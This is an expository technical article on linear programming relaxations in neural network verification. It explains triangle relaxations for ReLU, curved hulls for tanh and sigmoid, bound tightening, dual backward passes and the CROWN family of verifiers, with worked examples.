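# Linear programming relaxations in neural network verification: why they can be made exact for ReLU and not for tanh and sigmoid

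## The verification problem and three meanings of "tight"

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. The most studied requirement is robustness, which for an image classifier means that no slight change to the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph should alter the label. Testing cannot establish this, because a photograph can be changed slightly in infinitely many ways. As the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes, a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on inputs outside it.

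One common verification method replaces the network with linear inequalities that all its possible computations satisfy, then uses a linear program to find the worst case those inequalities allow. How well this works depends on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function inside each neuron. "Tight" has at least three meanings here, and the usual claim that the method is tight for ReLU and loose for the curved activations tanh and sigmoid does not hold for all of them.

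### Networks and activation functions

Each layer of a feed-forward network takes the list of numbers a that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b, called biases. The result, z = Wa + b, is an affine function of a. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry of z separately. For a single neuron, z denotes the pre-activation and a the output. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

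Three activation functions matter for what follows:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid(z) = eᶻ / (eᶻ + 1)
- tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)

The graph of ReLU (rectified linear unit) is two straight pieces that meet in a corner at zero. Sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. Both curves are S-shaped, bending upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right.

The graph of tanh is a stretched and shifted copy of the sigmoid graph, since tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1. This identity appears, slightly rearranged, among the exercises in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction for tanh by eᶻ gives (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1), which equals 2e²ᶻ/(e²ᶻ + 1) − 1. We can therefore convert a tanh network into a sigmoid network that computes the same function. For each neuron, we double the incoming weights,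 the bias and the outgoing weights, and subtract the old outgoing weights from the biases of the next layer. A geometric result about straight lines around the sigmoid curve also holds for tanh after the same stretch and shift.

### Robustness as a minimum

Verification starts with an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly and a small number ε. The allowed inputs are those that differ from x₀ by at most ε in every coordinate, and they form a box centred at x₀. For each rival class, the margin at an input x is the true class's score minus the rival's score. The network is robust on the box if the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is positive for every rival, so verification is a minimisation problem.

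A margin is the difference of two scores, each an affine function of the last hidden layer, so the verifier can add the margin to the network as a final layer with one output. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) converts more complicated properties to the same form, in which the network has a single output and the property is true if that output is positive on the whole input region.

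Their running example is small enough to solve by hand. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Two ReLU neurons have pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ − x₂ and outputs a₁ and a₂, and the network's output is y = −a₁ − a₂. The property to prove is y > −5. At most one of the two neurons is above zero for any input, so y = −|x₁ + x₂|. Its smallest value is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property holds with a margin of 1. Nobody can find the minimum by hand like this for a network with thousands of neurons.

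### Linear programs and relaxations

A linear program is the problem of minimising an affine function of some real variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* writes this as minimising cᵀx + d subject to Gx ≤ h and Ax = b. The points that satisfy the constraints form a polyhedron, a region with finitely many flat sides. Computers reliably solve even large linear programs, and some algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

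Most of the verification problem already has this form. The variables are the inputs and every z and a in the network. The box of inputs gives two inequalities per coordinate, each affine layer gives equations z = Wa + b, and the margin is an affine function to minimise. Only the activation functions do not fit. A polyhedron is convex, which means it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The graph of ReLU contains (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, ½). The graph of tanh contains (0, 0) and roughly (1, 0.762), whose midpoint is at height 0.381, while tanh(0.5) is about 0.462. No set of linear constraints can therefore describe either graph exactly. Bunel and colleagues note that adding the ReLU constraints turns an easy linear program into an NP-hard problem, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

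Verifiers can avoid this difficulty by solving a relaxation. The verifier first computes bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on each neuron's pre-activation z that hold for every input in the box. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which propagates the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. In the example, it gives −4 ≤ z₁ ≤ 4 and the same bounds for z₂. The verifier then replaces the equation relating z and a with linear inequalities that every point on the activation function's graph between l and u satisfies. The relaxed problem allows every combination of values that the network can produce and some that it cannot, so its minimum is never above the true minimum.

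A positive relaxed minimum proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the point that attains it may combine values of z and a that no input produces. Suppose the verifier in the example keeps only the crude inequalities 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ a₂ ≤ 4. The relaxed minimum of y is then −8, so the verifier cannot confirm that y > −5, even though this is true.

A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. Verification by relaxation is sound, apart from rounding errors. Definitions of "complete" vary more. Liu and colleagues require that the verifier never answers "unknown" and never raises a false alarm, and they treat termination separately. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls a sound algorithm complete if it terminates on every query. For discussing exactness,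 it is useful to combine these requirements and call a verifier complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property it is given.

A single relaxation is not complete in this sense. Verifiers recover completeness through splitting, also called branch and bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes as standard in state-of-the-art tools. The verifier divides the problem into cases, for instance by the sign of one neuron's pre-activation, and computes a bound for each. It discards the cases with a positive bound and divides the others again. It stops when no cases remain, which proves the property, or when it finds an actual input that violates the property.

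### Piecewise-linear networks

Whether splitting ever ends depends on the shape of the function the network computes. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, call a network piecewise linear if the input region can be divided into polyhedra so that the network is linear, up to a constant term, on each one. The number of polyhedra must be finite. Otherwise every network would qualify, because a single point is a polyhedron and every function is linear, up to a constant term, on a single point.

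The example network has two linear pieces. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the output is −x₁ − x₂, and where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, it is x₁ + x₂. Minimising over either piece is a linear program, and the smaller of the two answers is the true minimum, −4.

The same procedure works for every ReLU network. A ReLU neuron has two phases, a term Ehlers (2017) uses in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. In one phase z ≤ 0 and a = 0, and in the other z ≥ 0 and a = z. Each phase consists of only linear constraints, so once every neuron's phase is fixed, checking the property takes one linear program and no relaxation. A neuron whose limits l and u have the same sign is stable, meaning it has only one possible phase. If k neurons are unstable, with zero strictly between l and u, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of phases to check.

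Bunel and colleagues state that their definition excludes networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. Neither function is linear on any interval, so unless the curved parts happen to cancel, no finite division of the input region makes such a network linear on every part.

### What "tight" can mean

"Tight" can describe the relaxation of a single neuron. In this sense, a relaxation is tight if it equals the convex hull of the activation's graph between l and u, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. For an unstable ReLU neuron the hull is a triangle, which three linear inequalities describe completely. A linear program can therefore represent it exactly, and no other convex relaxation of that neuron taken alone is tighter. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the interval extends far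 enough on both sides of zero, the boundary of the tanh hull consists of two straight segments and parts of the tanh curve. Finitely many linear inequalities cannot reproduce a curved edge, so a linear program for a tanh network has to use a relaxation larger than the hull.

"Tight" may also describe the bound on the margin of the whole network, which is exact if it equals the true minimum. Tightness for each neuron does not guarantee this. Salman and colleagues warn that by "optimal" they mean the best relaxation of a single nonlinear constraint, not of the set of all behaviours of the network. Two small networks show how much these meanings can differ.

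In the example above, the upper side of the triangle gives a₁ ≤ (z₁ + 4)/2 and a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 4)/2. Since z₂ = −z₁, the sum a₁ + a₂ is at most 4, so the linear program returns −4, which is exact. Suppose we change the second neuron to z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the output to y = a₂ − a₁. The network then computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), whose minimum is 0. But the triangles allow x₁ + x₂ = 0, a₂ = 0, a₁ = 2, and the linear program returns −2. The bound is off by 2 even though each neuron has the best possible convex relaxation. Without splitting, the linear program is therefore exact for some ReLU networks and input boxes but not for others.

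Third, "tight" may mean that the bound becomes exact after finitely many splits. For ReLU this is always true. In the altered network one split at x₁ + x₂ = 0 is enough, because both neurons are linear on either side and both linear programs return 0. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe ReLU as convenient because a neuron split at zero is immediately linear in both branches. In the worst case the verifier has to split every unstable neuron, and then only plain linear programs remain. Exact verification can still be slow. Salman and colleagues mention that Reluplex, an early complete verifier for ReLU networks, can need several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons.

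Splitting the interval helps less for tanh than for ReLU, because every piece of tanh is still curved, however many splits are made. Splitting the interval from −4 to 4 at zero gives two arcs, and splitting again gives shorter arcs. With more splits, the relaxation gets thinner and the bound rises towards the true minimum, but generally doesn't reach it. An exception is when the quantity to minimise is tanh(z) itself. The minimum is then at z = l, where a good relaxation touches the curve, so the bound is exact before any split.

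A verifier often doesn't need exact bounds, because proving a property requires only the sign of the minimum. If the true margin of a tanh network is 0.3, the lower bound only has to rise above zero, and finitely many splits achieve that as long as the linear bounds converge to the curve as the intervals shrink. This is why Shi and colleagues can verify sigmoid and tanh networks by splitting. The hardest case is a true minimum of exactly zero. Finitely many linear programs settle that case for a ReLU network, as they do any other, but for a tanh network the lower bound may approach zero from below without reaching it after any number of splits, leaving the verifier with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

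## The triangle relaxation of a ReLU and the linear program built from it

For a linear program to represent a ReLU network, linear inequalities have to replace the equation a = max(0, z) at every unstable neuron, where l < 0 < u. Ehlers uses three:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z keep the output on or above the graph of ReLU. The remaining inequality keeps it on or below the chord, the straight line through the graph's endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u). Together, the three inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). They already imply l ≤ z ≤ u, because the chord lies below zero to the left of l and below the line a = z to the right of u.

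### Why the triangle is the convex hull

The triangle contains the whole graph. To show this, we only need to check that the graph never rises above the chord. If z ≤ 0, the output is 0, and the chord is at least 0 because z ≥ l. If z ≥ 0, the output is z, and the chord minus z equals −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is at least 0 because l < 0 and z ≤ u. Since the triangle is convex and contains the graph, it also contains the graph's convex hull.

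The hull also contains the triangle, so the two are the same set. Every point of the triangle lies on a vertical segment between a point of the graph and a point of the chord. Both ends of the chord are on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the chord, and therefore contains each of these vertical segments.

Salman and colleagues prove more generally that, for any bounded activation function on an interval, the convex hull of the graph is the region between the greatest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it. ReLU is convex, so the lower edge of this region is ReLU itself and the upper edge is the chord joining the endpoints of its graph.

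Bunel and colleagues derive the same triangle by relaxing an integer programming formulation of ReLU. They introduce a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1, and require a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ). These constraints describe ReLU exactly, since δ = 0 forces a = 0 and δ = 1 forces a = z. The relaxation lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. As δ grows, the limit uδ rises and the limit z − l(1 − δ) falls, so the output can be largest where the two are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives the chord, which bounds the triangle together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z.

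### How much error the triangle admits

The slope of the chord is between 0 and 1, so the vertical gap between the chord and the graph grows up to z = 0 and shrinks afterwards. The largest gap is the height of the chord at z = 0, which is −lu/(u − l). The triangle has base |l| and height u, so its area is |l|u/2.

The gap is smaller than both |l| and u, so a neuron that is almost stable adds little error even if its interval is wide. The intervals [−1, 1] and [−0.1, 1.9] have the same width, but the gap is 0.5 for the first and 0.095 for the second. A stable neuron adds no error, as Wong and Kolter (2018) point out for the same relaxation in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*.

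*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a looser upper limit on a. It represents each ReLU by two variables, z and a, each with its own constant bounds. Its algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, by letting a pair of variables temporarily violate a = max(0, z) and repairing the violation later. According to Bunel and colleagues, the linear constraints it keeps for an unstable neuron are a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u. The constraint a ≤ u is weaker than the chord, which never exceeds u because (z − l)/(u − l) is at most 1. The region becomes a trapezoid of area u²/2 + |l|u.

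| Interval for z | Vertical gap of the triangle | Area of the triangle | Area with a ≤ u instead of the chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| [−0.1, 1.9] | 0.095 | 0.095 | 1.995 |
| [−4, 4] | 2 | 8 | 24 |

In the two-neuron example from the previous section, where y = −a₁ − a₂, replacing the chords with a ≤ u lowers the relaxed minimum from −4 to −8. Bunel and colleagues trace the first steps of Reluplex's search for an input with y ≤ −5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero, then sets a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 4, which gives y = −5 while both pre-activations are still zero. The triangles exclude this assignment from the start because they limit each output to at most 2 at z = 0, and a₂ is 4.

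### The whole program

Write a⁽⁰⁾ for the network's input, and z⁽ⁱ⁾ and a⁽ⁱ⁾ for the lists of pre-activations and outputs in layer i. For a network with L layers, the verifier minimises the margin cᵀz⁽ᴸ⁾, where c has a 1 for the true class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. The constraints are:

- x₀ − ε ≤ a⁽⁰⁾ ≤ x₀ + ε in every coordinate
- z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ for every layer i from 1 to L
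- a = z for every hidden neuron with l ≥ 0
- a = 0 for every hidden neuron with u ≤ 0
- the three triangle inequalities for every unstable neuron

The verifier solves one such program for each rival class. Stable neurons need separate equations because the chord formula can exclude true ReLU outputs. For example, when l = 1 and u = 2, the formula gives a ≤ 2(z − 1), which excludes the point z = 1, a = 1.

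The program's size grows linearly with the number of neurons and weights. Its drawback is that l and u are constants in the triangle inequalities, so the verifier needs their values before it can construct the program.

### Computing l and u

Interval arithmetic gives a first set of bounds. The lower bound of a pre-activation is the sum of the bias, each positive weight times the lower bound of its input, and each negative weight times the upper bound of its input. Swapping the input bounds gives the upper bound. Applying ReLU to both results gives bounds on the ReLU's output. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) presents this rule and warns that the bounds can be quite loose.

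Interval bounds are exact in the first hidden layer, because the coordinates of the input vary independently within the box. They first become loose in the second layer. Suppose the example network has a further ReLU neuron with z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3. Interval arithmetic allows a₁ and a₂ to reach 4 together, so it gives −3 ≤ z₃ ≤ 5. But a₁ + a₂ = |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 4, so z₃ never exceeds 1.

Linear programming can recover the better bound. Ehlers builds the relaxation from the interval bounds, then minimises and maximises each node's value in turn subject to all the constraints. Bunel and colleagues describe a version that works layer by layer. Once the program contains the triangles for all layers before layer i, solving two linear programs per neuron gives the bounds l and u for layer i, which define that layer's triangles. For z₃, the chords of the first two neurons give a₁ + a₂ ≤ 4, so its maximum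 is 1, and the gap of the third neuron's triangle falls from 1.875 to 0.75.

The same calculation shows how errors accumulate. If the bounds on z₁ and z₂ had been −6 and 6 instead of −4 and 4, the chords would give only a₁ + a₂ ≤ 6. The upper bound on z₃ would then be 3, and the gap would double to 1.5. The program would still contain the correct input ranges, but the bound would be looser because the wider triangles admit outputs that no input produces. Each wider triangle loosens the bounds in the next layer, which widens the triangles there. Wong and Kolter say this gives an adversary too much freedom to construct activations in later layers, and Salman and colleagues list it among the sources of looseness that can be serious in very deep networks.

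Good bounds take a lot of computation, however. A network with a million hidden neurons requires two million linear programs before the verifier can begin on the margin. The programs within one layer are independent, and Salman and colleagues ran them in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 computing nodes. Wong and Kolter avoid solving them by using the dual problem, which yields valid but generally looser bounds. Tighter bounds than those from the triangles are possible with more computation. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) keeps the whole-number variables δ while optimising the bounds of intermediate layers, so each bound requires an integer program.

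Experiments by Bunel and colleagues suggest that the extra computation can be worthwhile on deeper networks. They tested verifiers on ACAS, a set of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with six layers of 50 hidden neurons. An integer-programming verifier was much slower with interval bounds than with bounds from the triangle relaxation. They also compared Ehlers's tool, which computes its bounds once, with a method that splits neurons the same way and uses the same triangles but recomputes l and u after every split. The recomputing method took 1.69 seconds on an average case, about a thousand times as long as Ehlers's tool, but still performed significantly better overall. On a set of shallower networks, where most verifiers finished quickly, recomputing the bounds made this method much slower than the others.

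The trade-off remains. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports that loose intermediate bounds still lead to more splitting and longer running times. Optimising these bounds still takes too much computation to be practical, because hidden neurons usually outnumber the outputs under test by several orders of magnitude.

### Adding the property under test

Ehlers tightens the bounds further by adding the negation of the property to the linear program. To prove that a margin is positive, the verifier adds the constraint that the margin is at most zero. The resulting l and u only have to hold for allowed inputs that violate the property. If no assignment satisfies all the constraints, no such input exists and the proof is complete.

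The altered example from the previous section illustrates the benefit. With z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and y = a₂ − a₁, the linear program returned −2 instead of 0, so it cannot prove the true property y > −1. Now suppose we add the constraint y ≤ −1, which is the same as a₁ ≥ a₂ + 1. Let s = x₁ + x₂, which lies between −4 and 4. The triangles require a₁ ≤ (s + 4)/2 and a₂ ≥ max(0, 2s), so the new constraint can hold only for s between −2 and 2/3.

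With these narrower bounds, the chord for the first neuron becomes a₁ ≤ (s + 2)/4. The difference a₁ − a₂ is now at most ½, which it reaches at s = 0. This contradicts a₁ ≥ a₂ + 1, so the second round proves the property without splitting any neuron.

The bounds must be computed in repeated rounds because the property constrains neurons in earlier layers as well as the output, so a better bound anywhere may improve the bounds everywhere else. If the property were left out, a neuron's bounds would depend only on the layers before it, and one careful pass from the first layer to the last would be enough. The rounds can still stop making progress before they determine whether the property holds, and Ehlers's tool then searches over the phases of the neurons. The bounds are also specific to one property, so a verifier cannot reuse them for another rival class.

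Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, revived the idea for larger networks. They use the dual problem because they think solving a linear program several times for each neuron takes too much computation. On a control task, repeated rounds of the method reduced the total width of the bounds in one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude. The starting bounds were almost vacuous because the input was restricted only to its valid range. Though robustness problems with a small ε leave less room for improvement, the method verified more robustness properties than the previous best on several benchmarks, including one with a model of 167,000 neurons. The α,β-CROWN verifier now incorporates it.

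### Max-pooling

Many image networks also contain max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. Let the inputs be v₁, …, vₖ with lower bounds l₁, …, lₖ. Ehlers relaxes a = max(v₁, …, vₖ) to:

- a ≥ vᵢ for every i
- a ≤ (v₁ − l₁) + … + (vₖ − lₖ) + max(l₁, …, lₖ)

The upper limit is valid because every term vᵢ − lᵢ is at least zero. If vⱼ is the largest input, the right-hand side is at least vⱼ − lⱼ + max(l₁, …, lₖ), which is at least vⱼ.

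Ehlers calls these the tightest linear constraints possible. Salman and colleagues state that they are not the optimal convex relaxation, as a small example confirms. If v₁ lies between 0 and 2 and v₂ between 0 and 1, the true output at v₁ = v₂ = 1 is 1, but Ehlers's upper limit, a ≤ v₁ + v₂, allows 2. The inequality a ≤ 1 + v₁/2 also holds for all allowed inputs, and it allows at most 1.5 at that point.

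Ehlers's constraints leave out the upper bounds of the inputs. His claim would be correct if the inputs had no upper bounds, since no tighter linear upper limit would then be valid everywhere. With upper bounds, a verifier can derive a tighter limit. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) derives one from the two inputs with the largest upper bounds, and in the example it gives exactly a ≤ 1 + v₁/2. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also uses the upper bounds, and obtains its inequalities from the faces of the convex hull.

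### Ehlers's experiments

Ehlers implemented the method in a tool called Planet and ran it on a laptop-class processor. Planet repeatedly tightened l and u until the combined change in all bounds fell below 1.0. To limit the time spent on large networks, it could also stop after 5,000 updates if it had updated every node's bounds at least three times.

One case study used a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has six inputs, 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer, 19 ReLU neurons and two ReLU outputs. For each of 100 example situations, Ehlers searched for the largest ε such that changing the inputs by up to ε never alters the prediction. The search produced 500 verification problems, each with a time limit of one hour.

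Ehlers compared Planet with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, and Yices, a solver for logical combinations of linear constraints. Both were too slow for practical use on the original problems. When he added his linear approximation to the input, Yices became faster but remained slower than Planet, and Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. The other solvers improved without Planet's specialised search, so much of the improvement came from the relaxation and its bounds. In a later comparison by Bunel and colleagues, most methods solved all 500 of these problems within about ten seconds each.

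The other case study used handwritten digits from MNIST. The network has 28 × 28 inputs, 507 convolutional nodes, 48 max-pooling nodes with 16 inputs each, 8 ReLU neurons and 10 ReLU outputs. It classified 95.05% of the test images correctly. Ehlers searched for images that the network scores much higher as a 2 than as any other digit. He also tested whether noise that left the pixels near the border unchanged could make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4.

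| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an image whose score for 2 leads every other score by at least 20? | Yes | 4 min 25 s |
| By at least 30? | Yes | 32 min 35 s |
| By at least 35? | Undecided | Stopped after 4 h |
| By at least 50? | No | 4 min 41 s |
| Can changes of up to 8% in each pixel turn the 3 into a 4? | No | 1 min 47 s |
| Changes of up to 12%? | Undecided | Stopped after 4 h |
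| Noise of any strength that differs by at most 5% between adjacent pixels? | No | 9 min 2 s |

Planet could settle the question for leads of 30 and 50 but not for 35, so difficulty did not simply increase with the size of the lead. Bunel and colleagues later found the same pattern in a controlled experiment, where properties that held or failed by a small margin took significantly longer to decide. A loose bound is enough to prove a property that holds by more than the relaxation's error. If the margin is smaller, the verifier has to reduce that error first.

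## Bounding the linear program through its dual

Solving so many linear programs takes a lot of computation, so Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound on the program's optimum without a solver. Given l and u, this requires a single backward pass through the network, which takes about as much work as computing a gradient and is fast enough to use during training.

### Weak duality

Suppose we want to minimise 3p + 2q subject to p + q ≥ 4, p ≥ 1 and q ≥ 0. Doubling p + q ≥ 4 and adding p ≥ 1 gives 3p + 2q ≥ 9, so the minimum is at least 9. Other weights give weaker bounds. For example, adding p + q ≥ 4, twice p ≥ 1, and q ≥ 0 gives 3p + 2q ≥ 6. Both bounds are valid because adding true inequalities with nonnegative weights gives another true inequality.

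The same method works for every linear program. We choose a nonnegative weight for each inequality and any weight for each equation, so that the weighted sum has the objective on its left side. The right side is then a lower bound on the optimum. This fact is called weak duality, and finding the weights that give the highest bound is the dual problem. If a linear program has a finite optimum, the highest bound equals it, as it does here at p = 1, q = 3. Salman and colleagues prove that this equality also holds for network relaxations with curved edges, as long as the slopes of the edges are bounded.

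A verifier needs only weak duality, so it can choose the dual variables by a quick rule. A poor choice loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

### The dual as a backward pass

Wong and Kolter's main theorem shows how to compute suitable weights one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Each output a gets a number ν̂ and each pre-activation z gets a number ν. A positive value means that raising a or z lowers the margin. The pass has three rules:

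- At the last layer, ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −c, where cᵀz⁽ᴸ⁾ is the margin.
- To go back through an affine layer, multiply by the transposed weights: ν̂⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁾.
- To go back through a ReLU, set ν = 0 if u ≤ 0 and ν = ν̂ if l ≥ 0. If the neuron is unstable, set ν = uν̂/(u − l) when ν̂ is positive and ν = αν̂ when ν̂ is negative, where α is any number between 0 and 1.

Apart from the rule for unstable neurons, this is how ordinary training computes gradients. Wong and Kolter therefore call it the dual network.

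The slopes for unstable neurons come from the triangle. If ν̂ is positive, the margin is smallest when a is as large as possible, so the chord, with slope u/(u − l), is the relevant constraint. If ν̂ is negative, the margin is smallest when a is as small as possible, so the lower edges a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z are relevant. Weighting them by 1 − α and α gives a ≥ αz, and the line a = αz passes through the origin and never rises above the graph of ReLU. In the dual problem, each unstable neuron can have its own α.

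After the pass reaches the input, the bound is

J = −Σᵢ b⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁾ − x₀ᵀν̂⁽⁰⁾ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ + Σ l·max(ν, 0),

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons and ‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ν̂⁽⁰⁾. The terms with the biases and x₀ give the margin at the centre of the box as it would be if every ReLU were replaced by a line through the origin with the slope used in the pass. The term with ε subtracts the most that an adversary can gain by moving each input coordinate by ε in the harmful direction.

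The last sum is the penalty from the relaxation. An unstable neuron with positive ν̂ adds the negative term lν = luν̂/(u − l), whose magnitude is ν̂ times the vertical gap of the triangle, −lu/(u − l). An unstable neuron with negative ν̂ adds nothing to this sum, but its α affects the values the pass sends to earlier layers. If no neurons are unstable, the network is affine on the whole box and J equals the true minimum.

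### A two-neuron example

The altered example from the first section has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and y = a₂ − a₁, on the box with centre x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 2. The true minimum of y is 0, but the linear program returns −2. The bounds are −4 and 4 for z₁ and −8 and 8 for z₂, so both chords have slope ½.

Raising a₁ lowers y, so ν̂₁ = 1 and ν₁ = ½. Raising a₂ raises y, so ν̂₂ = −1 and ν₂ = −α. Each of the two inputs then receives ½ − 2α. Since the biases and x₀ are zero, only the last two terms of J remain:

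J = −4|½ − 2α| − 2.

With α = ½, this gives −4. The best choice is α = ¼, which makes the contributions of the two neurons cancel at the inputs and gives −2, the optimum of the linear program. Whatever the network, the bounds are in the same order:

J with a fixed α ≤ optimum of the linear program ≤ true minimum.

In the example, the dual bound is −4, the linear program's optimum is −2, and the network's true minimum is 0. The gap between −4 and −2 comes from the choice of α, and a better choice closes it. The remaining gap, between −2 and 0, comes from the triangle relaxation. No α can close it, because no dual bound exceeds the program's optimum. In practice either gap can be large, and Salman and colleagues measured both by also running an exact solver.

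### Why Wong and Kolter fix α

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord, for every unstable neuron rather than searching for the best α. The rule for an unstable neuron then no longer depends on the sign of ν̂, so the whole backward pass is linear.

Linearity helps because the verifier also needs l and u for every hidden neuron. J bounds any linear function of a layer's pre-activations, so the verifier can treat a hidden layer as the output and compute J for each neuron with c = 1 and c = −1. With the fixed α, the verifier can reuse the same matrix products for both bounds of every neuron in the layer. It computes these bounds layer by layer, as it does with linear programs.

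These bounds can be far tighter than those from interval arithmetic. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.05. The true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85, and their relaxation followed it closely, while interval arithmetic gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. The method still takes a lot of computation because it needs a pass for every input coordinate and every unstable neuron, which Wong and Kolter call the part that scales worst.

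They also justify their choice theoretically, saying that u/(u − l) is the largest α that does not loosen the neuron's own term in the bound. But when ν̂ is negative, that term is zero for every α between 0 and 1, so this reason does not single out u/(u − l).

The fixed choice replaces the triangle with a parallelogram between the chord and a parallel line through the origin. The parallelogram's vertical gap is −lu/(u − l) at every z, whereas the triangle has this gap only at z = 0. The parallelogram's area is |l|u, twice that of the triangle. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) uses this constant gap to bound the error that builds up over several layers.

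### Better choices of α

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, chooses the lower line's slope, α, separately for each neuron. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes the rule as setting α to 1 if |u| ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the chord and the lower line. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 1.9, the area is 0.1 with α = 1, 0.19 with the parallelogram and 1.9 with α = 0.

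A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the margin, because the best α also depends on the other neurons. In the two-neuron example, l = −8 and u = 8 for the second neuron, so every α gives the same area. CROWN's rule sets α = 1, and J falls to −8.

| Method | α for the second neuron | J |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter | ½ | −4 |
| CROWN | 1 | −8 |
| α-CROWN | ¼ | −2 |

The last row is the method now known as α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). It treats the slopes as parameters and adjusts them by gradient steps to raise the bound. If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the optimum of the linear program. But α-CROWN also tunes the slopes used to compute l and u, which shrinks the triangles, so its bound can be better than the optimum of a linear program built from the original l and u. The bound is still no better than the optimum of a linear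 program whose l and u were each computed by solving a separate linear program.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a current version of this method. The verifier first computes interval bounds for every layer. It then repeats the backward pass, moves each α along the gradient of the certified bound, and resets any α that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Each improvement requires another full backward pass. The earlier method DeepPoly is the case with no gradient steps, where a simple rule sets every α to 0 or 1.

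Backward passes, unlike standard linear programming solvers, run well on graphics processors. Xu and colleagues used these passes inside branch and bound and report that it ran around 30 times faster than a basic branch and bound that solves linear programs.

The best α reaches the program's optimum only if l and u are no tighter than the constraints on earlier layers already imply, and a split breaks this condition. In the example, a linear program returns the exact minimum of 0 on the branch where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. But the backward pass minimises y = x₁ + x₂ over the whole box and returns −4, which is worse than the −2 it could reach before the split. Xu and colleagues show that branch and bound with these bounds alone is not complete, and they call a linear programming solver when they need to check whether a combination of splits is possible.

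*Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds a weight β ≥ 0 for each split constraint. In the example, z₁ ≥ 0 on this branch, so y ≥ y − βz₁ = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂). With β = 1 the bound is 0, which is exact. In *Beta-CROWN*'s tests on image classifiers, optimising α and β together worked best, and β mattered more than α. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how the α,β-CROWN verifier combines the two. The verifier runs α-CROWN first and splits only if the bound is too loose. After splitting, it evaluates thousands of subproblems in parallel, without solving a linear program for each.

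### Training a network against the bound

J is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so training can improve it directly. Wong and Kolter replace the margins in the usual training loss with their lower bounds J. This gives an upper bound on the worst loss anywhere in the box, which they minimise with ordinary gradient methods. On MNIST, they raised ε from 0.05 to 0.1 over the first half of training because some runs got stuck when they started at 0.1.

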